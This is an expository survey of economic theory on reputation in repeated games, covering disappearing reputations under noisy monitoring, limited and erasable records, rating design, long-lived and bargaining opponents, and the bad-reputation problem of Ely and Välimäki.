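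Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that a normal type cannot keep a reputation for commitment forever if observers see only noisy results. Take the restaurant whose meals are good 90 per cent of the time after high effort and 30 per cent of the time after low effort. The theorem needs the following conditions:

- Every result is possible after every action, so a bad meal never proves that the restaurant shirked.
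- Customers who saw enough meals could work out from the share of good ones how often the restaurant gives high effort.
- Customers have a single best reply to the committed restaurant, and a normal restaurant facing that reply would earn more in the current period by shirking.

In every Nash equilibrium, customers of a normal restaurant then become convinced in the long run that it is normal, meaning that the probability they assign to the commitment type tends to zero.

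The proof is by contradiction. If customers still thought both types possible after thousands of meals, the meals must have stopped helping them tell the types apart. Customers must therefore expect a normal restaurant to give high effort almost always, and they buy the high-priced product every time. But their belief has settled, so one more bad meal would hardly change it. A normal restaurant could then save the cost of effort and lose almost no trade, so it would shirk, which contradicts what customers expect.

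Suppose customers think a restaurant is equally likely to be the commitment type or the normal type, and they expect a normal restaurant to shirk one time in 20. A bad meal lowers the probability they assign to the commitment type from 50 to 43 per cent. If they expect a normal restaurant to shirk only one time in 100, a bad meal lowers that probability to 48.5 per cent. A normal restaurant therefore loses less of its reputation by shirking when customers expect it to shirk less often.

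When customers see effort itself, a single lapse reveals that a firm is normal, and the fear of being found out can keep it giving high effort forever. This exception to the theorem holds only when the commitment type always takes the same action. If the commitment type gives high effort three-quarters of the time, a single lapse doesn't reveal the firm's type, and the theorem applies even though customers see effort.

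Good service can continue after a firm loses its reputation. Cripps and colleagues show that play approaches an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows the firm is normal, and for this restaurant, some of those equilibria have good service. But if meals are such weak evidence of effort that a firm known to be normal always shirks, good service must eventually end.

### Patience first or time first

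The theorem is consistent with the payoff floor, which guarantees a patient restaurant nearly 2 in every equilibrium, because the two results take limits in a different order. To get the floor, we fix μ and then find how patient the restaurant must be. Cripps and colleagues fix δ and let time run until the belief is too small to guarantee nearly 2 to a restaurant with that δ. The table applies the earlier entropy calculation to a restaurant with δ = 0.99.

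| Current belief in the commitment type | Floor on the payoff from now on |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.59 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.39 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.19 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Below 1 |

The floor becomes worthless at a belief of about 1 in 82,000. If a normal restaurant shirks one time in 20 and customers expect this, the belief takes about 1,500 meals to fall from 1 per cent to that level. At δ = 0.999, it takes more than 23,000 meals.

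When a restaurant with δ = 0.99 opens, everything after the 1,500th meal carries less than a millionth of the total weight in its payoff. The later collapse of its reputation therefore barely affects the floor on that payoff, but it matters a great deal to customers who come then. An early customer and a late one should trust a firm differently, even if they have the same information about its payoffs and patience.

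In this argument the restaurant knows what customers think, because it sees the same meals they do and what they buy. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, drop that assumption and let the observer be long-lived. For example, what a firm infers from market prices may depend on its own output, which nobody else knows. A player in this position cannot tell directly when a lapse would do it little harm. Its reputation still disappears, because an observer who is nearly convinced by it acts on that belief, and the player eventually recognises this from the results. They also show that reputations disappear at a uniform rate across equilibria, so no choice of equilibrium can postpone the loss indefinitely. Reputations also disappear in games of known length, if the games are long enough.

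### Replacing the player unseen

Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputation needs something that keeps renewing observers' doubt about the player's type. For example, the player may change without observers noticing, as when a restaurant gets a new owner but keeps its name.

Mailath and Samuelson's *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* studies firms of this kind. A competent firm, the normal type, chooses its effort, while an inept firm can exert only low effort. A competent firm therefore works to avoid being mistaken for an inept one. Wolitzky's *Lecture 10* (2024) presents a version in which the type is redrawn with a fixed probability each period and customers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

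Without replacement, a competent firm never works in any pure-strategy sequential equilibrium. Suppose customers start at even odds that a restaurant is competent and expect every competent restaurant to work. Ten good meals in a row would raise their belief that it is competent to 99.998 per cent, and a bad meal would then lower it only to 99.988 per cent, so the restaurant could safely shirk. Customers foresee this and will not pay extra for a competent restaurant that has stopped working, since its meals are no better than an inept one's. A high reputation therefore brings no reward, and the restaurant has no reason to work to build one.

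Now suppose the restaurant changes hands with a probability of 1 per cent each period, and half of all new owners are competent. No run of good meals can raise customers' belief that the owner is competent above 99.3 per cent, and a bad meal at that point lowers it to 94.5 per cent. Because a bad meal always damages the restaurant's reputation, there is an equilibrium in which competent restaurants always work if the cost of effort is low enough. But replacement must not be too frequent. If the type were redrawn every period, customers would learn nothing about today's owner from yesterday's meals, and nobody would work.

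This result shows only that lasting effort is possible, since there is also an equilibrium in which nobody ever works. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations*, show that when some of the possible types are commitment types, a patient player can nearly secure its commitment payoff in every equilibrium, after every history and not just at the start.

The reason is that replacement also sets a lower bound on customers' belief that the owner is committed. Suppose the type has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being redrawn each period, and 1 per cent of new owners are committed to high effort. However bad the record, the probability that the current owner is committed is at least one in a million. From then on, customers' forecasting errors total at most 13.8, plus about 0.0001 per meal for the chance of another replacement. A restaurant with δ = 0.999 can therefore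 count on about 1.88 after any history. Without replacement, it could count on 1.96 at the opening and perhaps on nothing extra later.

Sometimes the observers themselves decide whether to replace a player. In *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025), voters see an incumbent's noisy results and either keep him or draw a new politician from a pool. Good politicians always work, while opportunists like being in office but dislike effort. If opportunists dislike effort only slightly, results are informative and politicians are patient, there is an equilibrium in which even opportunists always work. But there are also equilibria in which opportunists keep returning to office and shirking. In these, voters sometimes dismiss an incumbent with a better-than-average reputation, because they expect an opportunist at that stage of his career to shirk more than a new one would.

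If incentives are too weak to keep opportunists working in every period, the long-run outcome is better because opportunists eventually reveal their type and lose office. In every equilibrium, voters end up with a good politician whom they keep forever. Poor discipline makes records more informative, which helps observers who can act on them.

### Seeing only recent conduct

Many records cover only recent behaviour. *Limited Records and Reputation* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2009) analyses observers who see only a long-lived player's actions in the last K periods. A reputation can then recover, because a lapse drops out of the record after K periods.

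A normal firm with a clean record exploits its customers' trust by shirking. For the next K periods, every customer sees the lapse and knows that the firm is normal. Their trust still grows gradually, because they expect the firm to behave well while it works towards a clean record. Once the lapse is out of view, new customers can no longer tell the firm from a commitment type, and it shirks again. Liu and Skrzypacz call these episodes reputation bubbles. The informed customers gain from the firm's good conduct, and the uninformed customers who follow them bear the loss when it shirks.

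In this model, if K is large enough, a patient firm gets close to its commitment payoff in every equilibrium. This holds at every point in the game, so the firm doesn't eventually lose its reputation in the way Cripps and colleagues describe. However, its customers face recurring lapses.

These cycles depend on when cheating is most profitable. Liu and Skrzypacz assume that a firm gains more by shirking when customers trust it more. Pei assumes the opposite in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, using the example of a seller of customised goods whose buyers may return part of an order. Returned custom goods are hard to resell, so customising costs the seller more when the buyer is distrustful. If it were worth restoring a spoiled record when customising costs more, it would have been worth keeping the record clean when customising cost less. The seller therefore never spoils a clean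 record intending to restore it later.

A clean record can then end only once in a seller's life. Buyers in this model see how often the seller took each action in the last K periods, but not the order of those actions or how long the seller has been trading. They therefore think the break is unlikely to be happening now, and Pei shows that they give it a probability of at most (1 − δ)(1 − μ)/μ, which is about 10 per cent for μ = 1 per cent and δ = 0.999. A patient enough seller can nearly secure its commitment payoff even if buyers see only the last period.

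A longer window can make the service worse. Suppose buyers expect a normal seller to shirk exactly once every K periods. A buyer who sees one lapse in the window knows that the seller is normal, but she thinks the chance of another lapse today is only about 1/K. If K is 10 and she needs to be 80 per cent sure of good work, she keeps the order, so the seller can keep shirking every tenth period without being punished. If K is 4, she is only 75 per cent sure after seeing a lapse, so she returns part of the order.

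In Pei's model, buyers see what the seller did in the last K periods, and normal sellers work in almost all periods of every equilibrium as long as K is below a cutoff. The cutoff depends on how sure buyers need to be that the seller will work. The largest K below it is one if they need only even odds, four if they need to be 80 per cent sure, and 19 if they need to be 95 per cent sure.

### Erasing the bad parts

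Online sellers can get bad reviews deleted by paying buyers or threatening to sue them. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2023) models a seller that can erase each action from its record at a cost. An honest type always supplies good products and never erases anything. Buyers see the remaining record, but not how much the seller has erased or how long it has been in business.

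If erasing costs more than supplying good products, the usual lower bound on the seller's payoff holds. If it costs less, a normal seller still builds a reputation with positive probability, and once it has a long enough good record, it earns more than its commitment payoff. But if sellers stay in the market long enough, their payoff at the start is close to what a seller that nobody trusts would earn, even if most sellers are honest.

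Suppose that nine in ten new sellers are honest, that the rest always supply bad products and erase the evidence, and that sellers last 1,000 periods on average. An honest seller's record is empty only in its first period, while a dishonest seller's record stays empty for life. Fewer than 1 per cent of sellers with empty records are therefore honest, so buyers take an honest newcomer for a long-established dishonest seller. In equilibrium some normal sellers do build up good records, but for the same reason buyers are slow to trust any seller with a short record.

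A normal seller will wait only a limited time for trust, since it can always cheat, erase the evidence and keep its current record. When honest sellers live long, proving honesty takes a longer record than a normal seller is willing to build. Some normal sellers then give up at the start and openly supply bad products, which earns them almost nothing. The other normal sellers can't expect to earn more, because if they did, the sellers who gave up would copy them.

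Showing less of the honest sellers' history does not solve the problem. In an earlier draft, Pei let honest sellers commit to any rule for disclosing only part of their record. For a long-lived seller, this helps only if honest sellers are so common that buyers would trust a seller they knew nothing about.

The available evidence fits the idea that bad reviews go missing. Pei cites research on eBay in which 99.3 per cent of reviews were positive, although far more than 0.7 per cent of buyers were dissatisfied. Bad reviews may have been deleted, but buyers may also hesitate to post them. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017) found that scores in an online marketplace rose sharply over time, and that at least 35 to 45 per cent of the rise came from raters applying lower standards. Raters were candid in a new kind of feedback while it was private, but its scores began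 to inflate once the marketplace made them public.

### Learning from other buyers' choices

In markets without formal records, buyers may know little about a seller except who else buys from it. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2020) is motivated by markets for malaria drugs, fruit and milk powder in developing countries, where distrust has persisted. Each buyer in the model sees every earlier buyer's choice, but only the seller's actions from the last K periods.

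There are equilibria in which the seller earns no more than in the worst equilibrium of the stage game, however patient it is and however large K is. Play starts in a phase of distrust. If the seller supplied a good product last time, the next buyer trusts the seller with a small probability, and once one buyer has done so, later buyers do too.

The more patient the seller, the smaller that probability can be. In Pei's example, a good product costs a distrusted seller 1, and a trusted seller earns 2 per period. The effort is worthwhile if the probability is at least about 5.6 per cent at δ = 0.9, or about 0.5 per cent at δ = 0.99. In the second case, the seller may supply good products at a loss for some 200 periods before anyone trusts it, and the gains from trust then only just repay the losses. Unlike a patient firm with noisy public results, which is protected early on but not later,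 this seller does well eventually, but too late to profit overall.

Raising K to a larger fixed number does not rule out these equilibria. Inspecting a small random share of products can rule them out, provided that inspectors certify the good ones and nobody can forge the certificate. Suppose inspectors check 5 per cent of products and a buyer thinks a product has a 10 per cent chance of being good. A certificate raises her estimate to 100 per cent, so she buys, and later buyers learn from her choice. If inspectors flag only bad products, the absence of a flag raises her estimate only to 10.5 per cent. Pei finds that such flags alone do not restore the seller's returns from good conduct.

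### Designing what observers see

A platform that controls the record can decide how much of it buyers see. *Sustainable reputations with rating systems* (Ekmekci, 2011) studies a product-choice game in which a central mechanism receives all past results and announces a rating by a fixed rule. Buyers do not see the past results themselves.

If everyone knows that the seller is normal, hiding information can't improve on the payoffs that full information allows. But for a seller that may be a commitment type, Ekmekci constructs a system with a finite number of ratings and an equilibrium in which the seller expects nearly its Stackelberg payoff after every history. Buyers who saw every result would eventually learn that the seller is normal, but those who see only a rating can't add up the small clues from thousands of sales, so they remain uncertain and the seller stays motivated. Other finite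 systems make almost all buyers better off and the seller worse off, so who gains also depends on the rating rule. Ekmekci proves only that good equilibria exist under such systems, so a platform that adopts one could still end up in a bad equilibrium.

Platforms and others who rely on a record can look for signs of these problems. Each change in the last column applies under the conditions of the model it comes from.

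| Sign | Likely cause | What a designer can change |
|---|---|---|
| After a very long record, new bad results no longer affect trade | Observers' beliefs have settled | Publish a coarse rating instead of the full history; where owners change unseen, give recent results more weight |
| Lapses follow soon after the previous one drops out of view | The seller is exploiting a clean record | Keep lapses visible for longer |
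| Lapses recur at regular intervals and cost the seller nothing | The window is so long that one lapse predicts little | Shorten the window |
| Complaints are common but bad reviews are rare | Sellers erase reviews, or buyers are afraid to post them | Make deletion more expensive than good service; show the number of sales beside the number of reviews; collect some feedback privately |
| Good newcomers wait a very long time for their first customers | Buyers mostly copy one another | Certify a random sample of good products |

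The second and third rows require opposite changes to the window, so a designer first needs to know whether the seller saves more by cheating buyers who trust it or buyers who don't. A caterer paid in advance for a large order probably saves more by cheating buyers who trust it, so lapses should stay visible for longer. A short window may be enough for a tailor whose distrustful customers send suits back.

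## Checking whether the other side is patient too

In the product-choice game, the guarantee that a patient firm earns nearly 2 relies on each customer buying only once. But many records come from relationships that both sides expect to last, such as those between a supplier and its main buyer or an employer and a union. The side observing the record then also cares about its own future payoffs, and the guarantee can fail.

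### Why a patient customer may hold back

Suppose the firm sells to one customer who returns every period. If it always exerts high effort, she comes to expect high effort, just as a series of one-time customers would. But Mailath and Samuelson point out that she learns only what the firm will do if she carries on as before, not how it would react if she changed her behavior.

An example of the problem, adapted from the economist Klaus Schmidt, also works in the product-choice game. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the firm is an enforcing type, and that otherwise it is either normal or committed to high effort. The enforcing type gives high effort as long as the customer follows a fixed schedule of buying the low-priced product in two periods out of every five. If she departs from the schedule, it shirks forever.

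If both sides are patient, there is an equilibrium in which every type gives high effort and the customer keeps to the schedule. Her average payoff is 2.6 and the firm's is 1.2. If she bought the high-priced product every time, she would earn 3 from a normal or committed firm but only about 1 from an enforcing one, or 2.4 on average. She therefore never tries it, and never learns which type of firm she faces. A one-time customer would buy the high-priced product, because any punishment would fall on someone else.

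A normal firm would like to tell her that it has no such plan, but it cannot show this through its conduct. All types give high effort while she keeps to the schedule, and if the firm shirked, she would learn only that it is not committed.

The threat need not come from a peculiar type. *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent* (Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues, 1996) gives an example with only a normal type and a type committed to the Stackelberg action. In one equilibrium, the normal type earns 1, although its Stackelberg payoff is 2.

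### What the firm can still count on

Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas (1996), in *Reputation in perturbed repeated games*, found how much of the guarantee survives when the player with the reputation is far more patient than its opponent. Their bound uses the opponent's security level, the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold it. An opponent who has come to expect the committed action will not keep choosing responses that earn it less than this level, but it may choose any other response. The patient player can therefore count on

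the lowest payoff it gets from the committed action, over all responses that leave the opponent at least its security level.

In the product-choice game, the customer's security level is 1, her payoff from buying the low-priced product when the firm always shirks. Against high effort, she earns 3 from the high-priced product and 2 from the low-priced one. Both exceed 1, so the bound allows either response, including buying the low-priced product, which gives the firm 0. The firm can earn at least 1 by always shirking, so its guarantee falls from 2 to 1, and its reputation adds nothing.

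The table shows the bound for other games. In the standards game, two firms earn nothing unless they choose the same technical standard. If they do, the firm that prefers that standard earns 3 and the other earns 1.

| Game | Stackelberg payoff | Opponent's security level | Guarantee against a long-lived opponent | Guarantee without any reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product choice | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
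| Standards | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Chain store, Selten's payoffs | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the standards game, if a firm insists on its favorite standard, its opponent must go along at least three-quarters of the time to earn 0.75. The firm therefore gets at least three-quarters of 3, or 2.25. This bound does not depend on which other types the opponent thinks possible. A player also cannot improve it by imitating a type with a more complicated rule, as long as the rule has finite complexity.

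### When holding back cannot pay

The chain store keeps its full guarantee because a price war already holds a competitor down to its security level, so a competitor that stays out has no worse punishment to fear. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests* (1993), Klaus Schmidt calls this a game of conflicting interests and proves that a sufficiently patient player gets at least its commitment payoff in every Nash equilibrium.

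How patient the informed player must be depends on its opponent. Suppose Selten's chain faces a single competitor, with discount factor δ₂, that can enter in every period. The competitor can always earn 1 per period by staying out. If it enters and the chain starts a price war, its payoff falls by 1 in that period. If the chain gives way, its payoff rises by at most 1 in each period from then on. So the competitor enters only if it believes the chain will give way with probability at least (1 − δ₂) ÷ (2 − δ₂), and this threshold is higher if it expects the chain to fight for some time first.

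Each price war therefore raises the belief that the chain always fights by a factor of at least 2 − δ₂, on average. This limits the number of price wars to log(1/μ) ÷ log(2 − δ₂), by the same reasoning that limits the number of customers who decline. The table sets μ at 1 per cent and assumes that all the price wars come first.

| Competitor's δ₂ | Smallest chance of sharing that tempts it | Most price wars | Chain's floor at δ = 0.99 | Chain's floor at δ = 0.999 |
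|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plays once) | 50% | 6 | 4.71 | 4.97 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 48 | 3.09 | 4.77 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 462 | Below 2 | 3.15 |

A patient competitor will keep testing the chain for even a small chance of a lasting prize. When both have a δ of 0.99, the floor is below the 2 that the chain could earn by always sharing. Celentani and colleagues suggest interpreting unequal patience as a difference in how often the parties play. A chain that meets many similar competitors in turn has more at stake in its reputation than any one of them has in testing it.

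In a 1992 version of the paper, Schmidt also shows that conflicting interests are necessary. In almost any other game, some small doubt about the player's type allows an equilibrium in which the player gets clearly less than its commitment payoff, however patient the player is.

### When accidents reveal the punishments

The customer in the first example never departs from the schedule, so she never learns how the firm would react if she did. Celentani and colleagues consider a firm that observes her purchases only with noise. It will sometimes think she has departed when she hasn't, and carry out whatever punishment it has planned. She eventually learns how it reacts, and no longer has to fear a punishment that the firm does not intend.

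They prove that a patient firm can then secure nearly what it would get by publicly committing to a whole plan of rewards and punishments. If the customer is also patient, but less so than the firm, this is close to the firm's highest feasible payoff that leaves the customer at her security level. In the product-choice game with very little noise, the firm could exert high effort in just over a third of periods and shirk for a long time whenever the customer refused the high-priced product. The customer would average just over 1 and the firm about 2.67, well above its Stackelberg payoff.

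This guarantee needs stronger assumptions. The customer must give some probability to every fixed rule that depends on a limited stretch of past play, including this rather exploitative one. The firm must also be more patient when accidents are rarer, because the customer takes longer to learn from them.

### When both sides are equally patient

A reputation can fail when the players are equally patient, even if they want the same thing. Suppose two partners each earn 1 in every period when both invest in a project, and nothing otherwise. One of them may be a type that always invests. Cripps and Thomas (1997), in *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games*, show that this partner may earn close to nothing if the other thinks that type is unlikely and both are patient.

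In the construction explained in *Lecture 5* (Pei, 2023), the uninformed partner does not invest during a long initial phase. The informed partner nearly always does, but a normal one has a small chance of holding back in each period. If it holds back in a period when the uninformed partner has invested, they never cooperate again. The uninformed partner would therefore gain one period's payoff by investing early, but risk losing all later ones. Near the end of the phase, a 1 − δ chance that the informed partner holds back is enough to deter early investment. At δ = 0.99, that chance is only 1 per cent.

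Since the informed partner was almost certain to invest anyway, each investment barely raises its reputation, so the phase can last a long time. For very patient partners, the construction can lower their payoff to about 1 ÷ (1 + log(1/μ)), using natural logarithms. With μ at 1 per cent, that is 0.18 instead of 1, and at δ = 0.99 the wait lasts about 170 periods. Pei adds that the result fails if the partners can renegotiate, or if one possible type randomises over all its actions.

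*On the Non-Existence of Reputation Effects in Two-Person Infinitely-Repeated Games* (Chan, 2000) generalised this negative result. When the players are equally patient and commitment types are rare enough, almost any payoff a player could earn without a reputation remains possible with one. Chan concludes that the earlier positive results apply only when one player is infinitely more patient than the other.

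There are two exceptions, and in both the opponent's best reply to the committed action gives the player its highest possible payoff. In the first, the committed action is also the player's best choice whatever the opponent does. In the second, called strictly conflicting interests, the best reply also holds the opponent to its security level. The chain-store game is an example of the second, and Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005) prove in *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests* that the chain gets nearly its full commitment payoff as both sides become patient.

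Their argument improves on the count of price wars above, in which the competitor could hope for a lasting prize. A normal chain that could soon have every market to itself will give way only if it still expects an average payoff of nearly 5. But whenever the chain averages nearly 5, the competitor gets little more than the 1 it would get by staying out. With Selten's payoffs, the competitor therefore enters for the last time only if it thinks there is at least a 3/8 chance that the chain will share at once, however patient both are. The competitor's beliefs then change quickly, and the number of price wars does not grow with patience.

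The result requires that only one side's type be uncertain and that other unusual types be rare. If the competitor thought the chain was likely to be a type that generously rewards persistent entrants, it might keep entering long enough to make the chain's reputation too costly.

The order of moves also matters. Pei reports that Atakan and Ekmekci (2012) recover the full guarantee for equally patient players, in games of strict conflict and in games like the joint project, if one player sees the other's move before choosing. Suppose the uninformed partner invests early and the informed partner sees this. The informed partner could invest too, be taken for the committed type and earn nearly 1 from then on. It would refuse only if it expected to earn nearly 1 anyway. In this game both partners would then earn nearly 1, so the refusal would not punish the uninformed partner for investing.

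### Two stubborn bargainers

When each side may be the type that never gives in, both can try to exploit the other's doubt, as in Kreps and Wilson's two-sided price war. The standard bargaining model is Abreu and Gul's (2000). *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) presents it as a war of attrition. Two parties divide a surplus of 1, and each demands 0.6. Whoever concedes gets 0.4 and the other gets 0.6, but delay makes both amounts worth less. A stubborn type never concedes, while a normal type may concede at any time.

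Suppose both parties discount the future at a rate of 0.1 a year. A normal party that waits loses 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 a year through delay and gains 0.2 if the other concedes first. It is willing to wait only if the other concedes at a rate of at least 0.04 ÷ 0.2 = 0.2 a year. In equilibrium each side concedes at exactly that rate, which keeps the other indifferent.

Each side's reputation for stubbornness then grows by about 22 per cent a year as long as that side holds out. A reputation that starts at 0.01 reaches certainty after 23 years, and one that starts at 0.001 takes 35. But both must reach certainty at the same time, because a normal party that knew its opponent was stubborn would concede immediately. The less credible side therefore concedes at the start with probability 1 − 0.001/0.01 = 0.9, so that if it doesn't concede, its reputation rises from 0.001 to 0.01 and matches the other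 side's.

| Prior of stubbornness (A, B) | Discount rate (A, B) | A concedes at once | Normal types' payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.01 | 0.1, 0.1 | 90% | 0.40, 0.58 |
| 0.01, 0.01 | 0.1, 0.1 | Never | 0.40, 0.40 |
| 0.01, 0.01 | 0.2, 0.1 | 90% | 0.40, 0.58 |

When both sides are equally patient, who concedes at once depends only on the ratio of their priors. Priors of one in a million and one in ten million would give the same 90 per cent chance of an immediate concession. When the two sides are evenly matched, delay wastes a fifth of the surplus.

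In the last row, A is twice as impatient as B. B must then concede twice as fast to keep A willing to wait, so B's reputation also grows twice as fast, and A has to make up the difference by conceding at the start with some probability. Doubling A's impatience hurts A as much as making A ten times less credible.

People seem more obstinate than the model predicts. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser cite a 2015 laboratory test in which subjects responded to the possibility of stubborn types, but made more aggressive demands and fought longer than predicted.

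### Contracts and soft imitators

Abreu and Pearce showed in 2007 that if players in a repeated game can offer each other binding divisions of future gains, a small doubt about types can determine a single division. Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of Reputation Effects in Repeated Games with Contracts*, shows that this result depends on being able to tell the unusual types apart from the start.

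Wolitzky's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each player 1. Suppose the only unusual type is a tough one that defects and demands a payoff of 1 until it gets it. Each normal player can then get 1 by imitating this type, because the other player will have to concede eventually and has no reason to delay.

If there is also a soft type that makes the same demand but may accept less at any moment, a player who faces a tough-looking opponent has a reason to wait, because the opponent may be soft. If only one in ten of the unusual types is tough, this wait can last 23 years at a discount rate of 0.1, and a payoff of 1 after 23 years is worth 0.1 today. Imitating the tough type is then hardly worthwhile, and any efficient division that gives each player between 0.1 and 1.9 is possible in equilibrium.

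A patient player can benefit from reputation against short-lived observers as long as they see some chance that the player is the right type. If the observer is equally patient, the observer must also think that soft players who imitate that type are rare.

### One reputation in two disputes

A reputation for toughness can also be a disadvantage when it covers several disputes. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser study a central player, such as an employer, that bargains with two opponents at once, such as two unions. The employer is either stubborn in both disputes or normal in both, and everyone sees every concession, so conceding to one union shows the other that the employer can be made to concede.

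Suppose the larger union is the most credible, with a prior of 0.1, while the employer has a prior of 0.01 and the smaller union 0.001. In two separate disputes, the employer would concede at once to the larger union with probability 0.9, and the smaller union would concede at once to the employer with the same probability. When the disputes are linked, the larger union waits at first while the other two hold out against each other. The employer now loses more by conceding, because it would lose both disputes together. To keep the employer bargaining, the smaller union must concede faster in this early phase. This builds the smaller union's reputation, so it has less need to concede at the start.

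The smaller union gains from the link, while the employer and the larger union both lose. The employer's loss grows with the stakes of its dispute with the larger union and does not vanish as all three priors shrink towards zero in the same proportions. If the employer is at least as credible as both unions, the link has no effect.

### Comparing the two sides

Someone who relies on a reputation in a long-term relationship should compare how much each side would lose by waiting. A manufacturer may have a good record of refusing price increases, but a supplier with large cash reserves and no other urgent business can test that record for years. The manufacturer's position is stronger if dozens of other suppliers are watching, because it has more to lose by giving in than any one supplier could gain.

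The next check is how much worse off the manufacturer could make the supplier. If the supplier would earn no more by accepting the manufacturer's price than by selling elsewhere, the manufacturer can't make it any worse off, and it will respond to the manufacturer's record. If the relationship is worth a great deal to the supplier, it may not take a step that would help both, such as investing in a dedicated production line, because it doesn't know what the manufacturer would do next.

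Years of smooth dealing are weak evidence of whether the manufacturer is patient. Late deliveries, billing errors and misunderstandings are more informative, because they show how the manufacturer reacts when the supplier departs from the usual pattern.

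## Checking whether good conduct can look bad

In the product-choice game, a firm that wants to look good has to do good work. But in some trades, the right service is sometimes the same one a dishonest supplier would provide. An honest supplier can then protect its reputation by withholding that service, and customers who foresee this stay away.

### The honest mechanic

The standard example comes from *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), and *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out the proof. A mechanic meets a new customer every period. Half of all cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine, but only the mechanic can tell which. A customer gains u from the right repair, loses a larger amount w from the wrong one, and gets nothing if she doesn't hire him.

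The normal type is an honest mechanic whose payoffs are the same as the customer's. The commitment type is a bad mechanic who replaces the engine whatever the car needs. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic made, but never what the cars needed.

Let u = 1, w = 2 and μ = 1 per cent. If customers could not see the mechanic's record, an honest one would have no reason to make a wrong repair. Each customer would hire him and expect to gain 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.985. Letting customers see the record destroys this market if the mechanic is patient.

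Suppose at first that an honest mechanic always makes the right repair. He replaces half the engines he sees and tunes up the rest, while a bad mechanic replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is bad. A single tune-up proves that he is honest. Customers hire him as long as they think the chance he is bad is at most two-thirds. If that chance starts at 1 per cent, seven replacements in a row raise it to 56 per cent. An eighth raises it to 72 per cent, so nobody hires him again.

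Now suppose that the eighth customer's car really does need an engine. If the honest mechanic replaces it, he earns u today and nothing afterwards, a payoff of (1 − δ)u. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses w today but proves his honesty and earns u in every later period, a payoff of δu − (1 − δ)w. The wrong repair is better for him if

δ > (u + w) ÷ (2u + w),

which is 3/4 in the example. At δ = 0.9, the wrong repair earns him 0.7 and the right one 0.1.

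A patient honest mechanic would therefore give the eighth customer a tune-up whatever her car needed, and a bad one would replace her engine. Either way she loses 0.5 on average, so she doesn't hire him. Seven replacements are then enough to end his business, so the honest mechanic has the same reason to mistreat the seventh customer. She doesn't hire him either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first. Although the first customer is 99 per cent sure that the mechanic is honest, she doesn't hire him, so he never gets a chance to prove it.

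The mechanic cannot avoid this problem by randomising. Customers hire him only if he makes the right repair often enough, and in the example this means that each engine replacement raises the odds that he is bad by at least a fifth. There is always some level of suspicion above which nobody hires him, and when suspicion is just below that level, one more replacement would end his business.

This argument assumes that customers always hire a mechanic they know is honest. Wolitzky calls equilibria with this property renegotiation-proof, on the idea that people would not stick to an arrangement that leaves everyone worse off for no reason. Without the assumption, customers can sometimes hire the mechanic. If they would rarely hire even a proven honest mechanic, he gains little by proving his honesty and may as well replace an engine that needs replacing.

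But this works only if a proven reputation for honesty is worth very little. At the last record on which customers still hire, a proven honest mechanic's expected average payoff must be at most (1 − δ)(u + w)/δ, which is 0.03 at δ = 0.99. The number of replacements it takes to drive customers away has a limit that does not depend on δ, so the honest mechanic's payoff still falls to zero as he becomes more patient.

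### When reputation is bad in general

Ely and colleagues identify the features of the example that matter. A patient player can earn no more than if everyone stayed away when these conditions hold:

- Observers can refuse to deal with the player, and a refusal hides what the player would have done.
- Every action that attracts observers, and that the player might be willing to take, sometimes produces a bad sign. A bad sign is a result that is more likely under the bad type's action than under any other.
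- The player can make bad signs rarer by doing something that observers do not want.
- Nothing worse than a refusal can happen to the player. Otherwise, the threat of a harsher punishment might keep it honest.
- Types committed to good conduct are sufficiently unlikely.

The problem can also arise when the player isn't an expert with private information. In another of their examples, a lecturer can teach well or badly, and can collect student evaluations honestly or rig them. Honest evaluations are good nine times in ten after good teaching and one time in ten after bad teaching, while rigged ones are always good. A lecturer who had only one class to teach would teach well and collect honest evaluations. But if students suspect that the lecturer may be a bad type, one more poor set of evaluations could stop them from enrolling, so even a good lecturer is tempted to rig them. Teaching then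 no longer affects the evaluations, so the lecturer has no reason to make an effort, and students don't enrol because they foresee this.

The problem can disappear if the player has an attractive action that nobody would mistake for the bad type's. In the example, suppose the mechanic can hand over cash with a repair. If the gift is more than 0.5, it makes up for the average loss from an indiscriminate repair, and there is an equilibrium in which an honest mechanic gives the cash once, at his first job, and customers trust him from then on. If the gift is too small to attract customers by itself, it changes nothing.

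In the product-choice game, a small chance that the firm was the Stackelberg type was enough to guarantee a patient firm's payoff. Here the Stackelberg type is a perfect mechanic, who always makes the right repair, and a small chance that the mechanic is this type seldom helps. An honest mechanic about to lose his customers needs to show that he isn't bad, and he can't do that by replacing an engine, even when a perfect mechanic would do the same. Each needed replacement also halves the odds that he is perfect rather than bad.

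Customers would hire regardless of what an honest mechanic does if they believe the probability of the perfect type is at least (w − u)/(u + w), which is one-third in the example. When both special types are rare, the bad result holds unless the perfect type is far more likely than the bad one. The required ratio of the perfect type's probability to the bad type's grows without limit as both become rarer.

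### Advisers who avoid seeming biased

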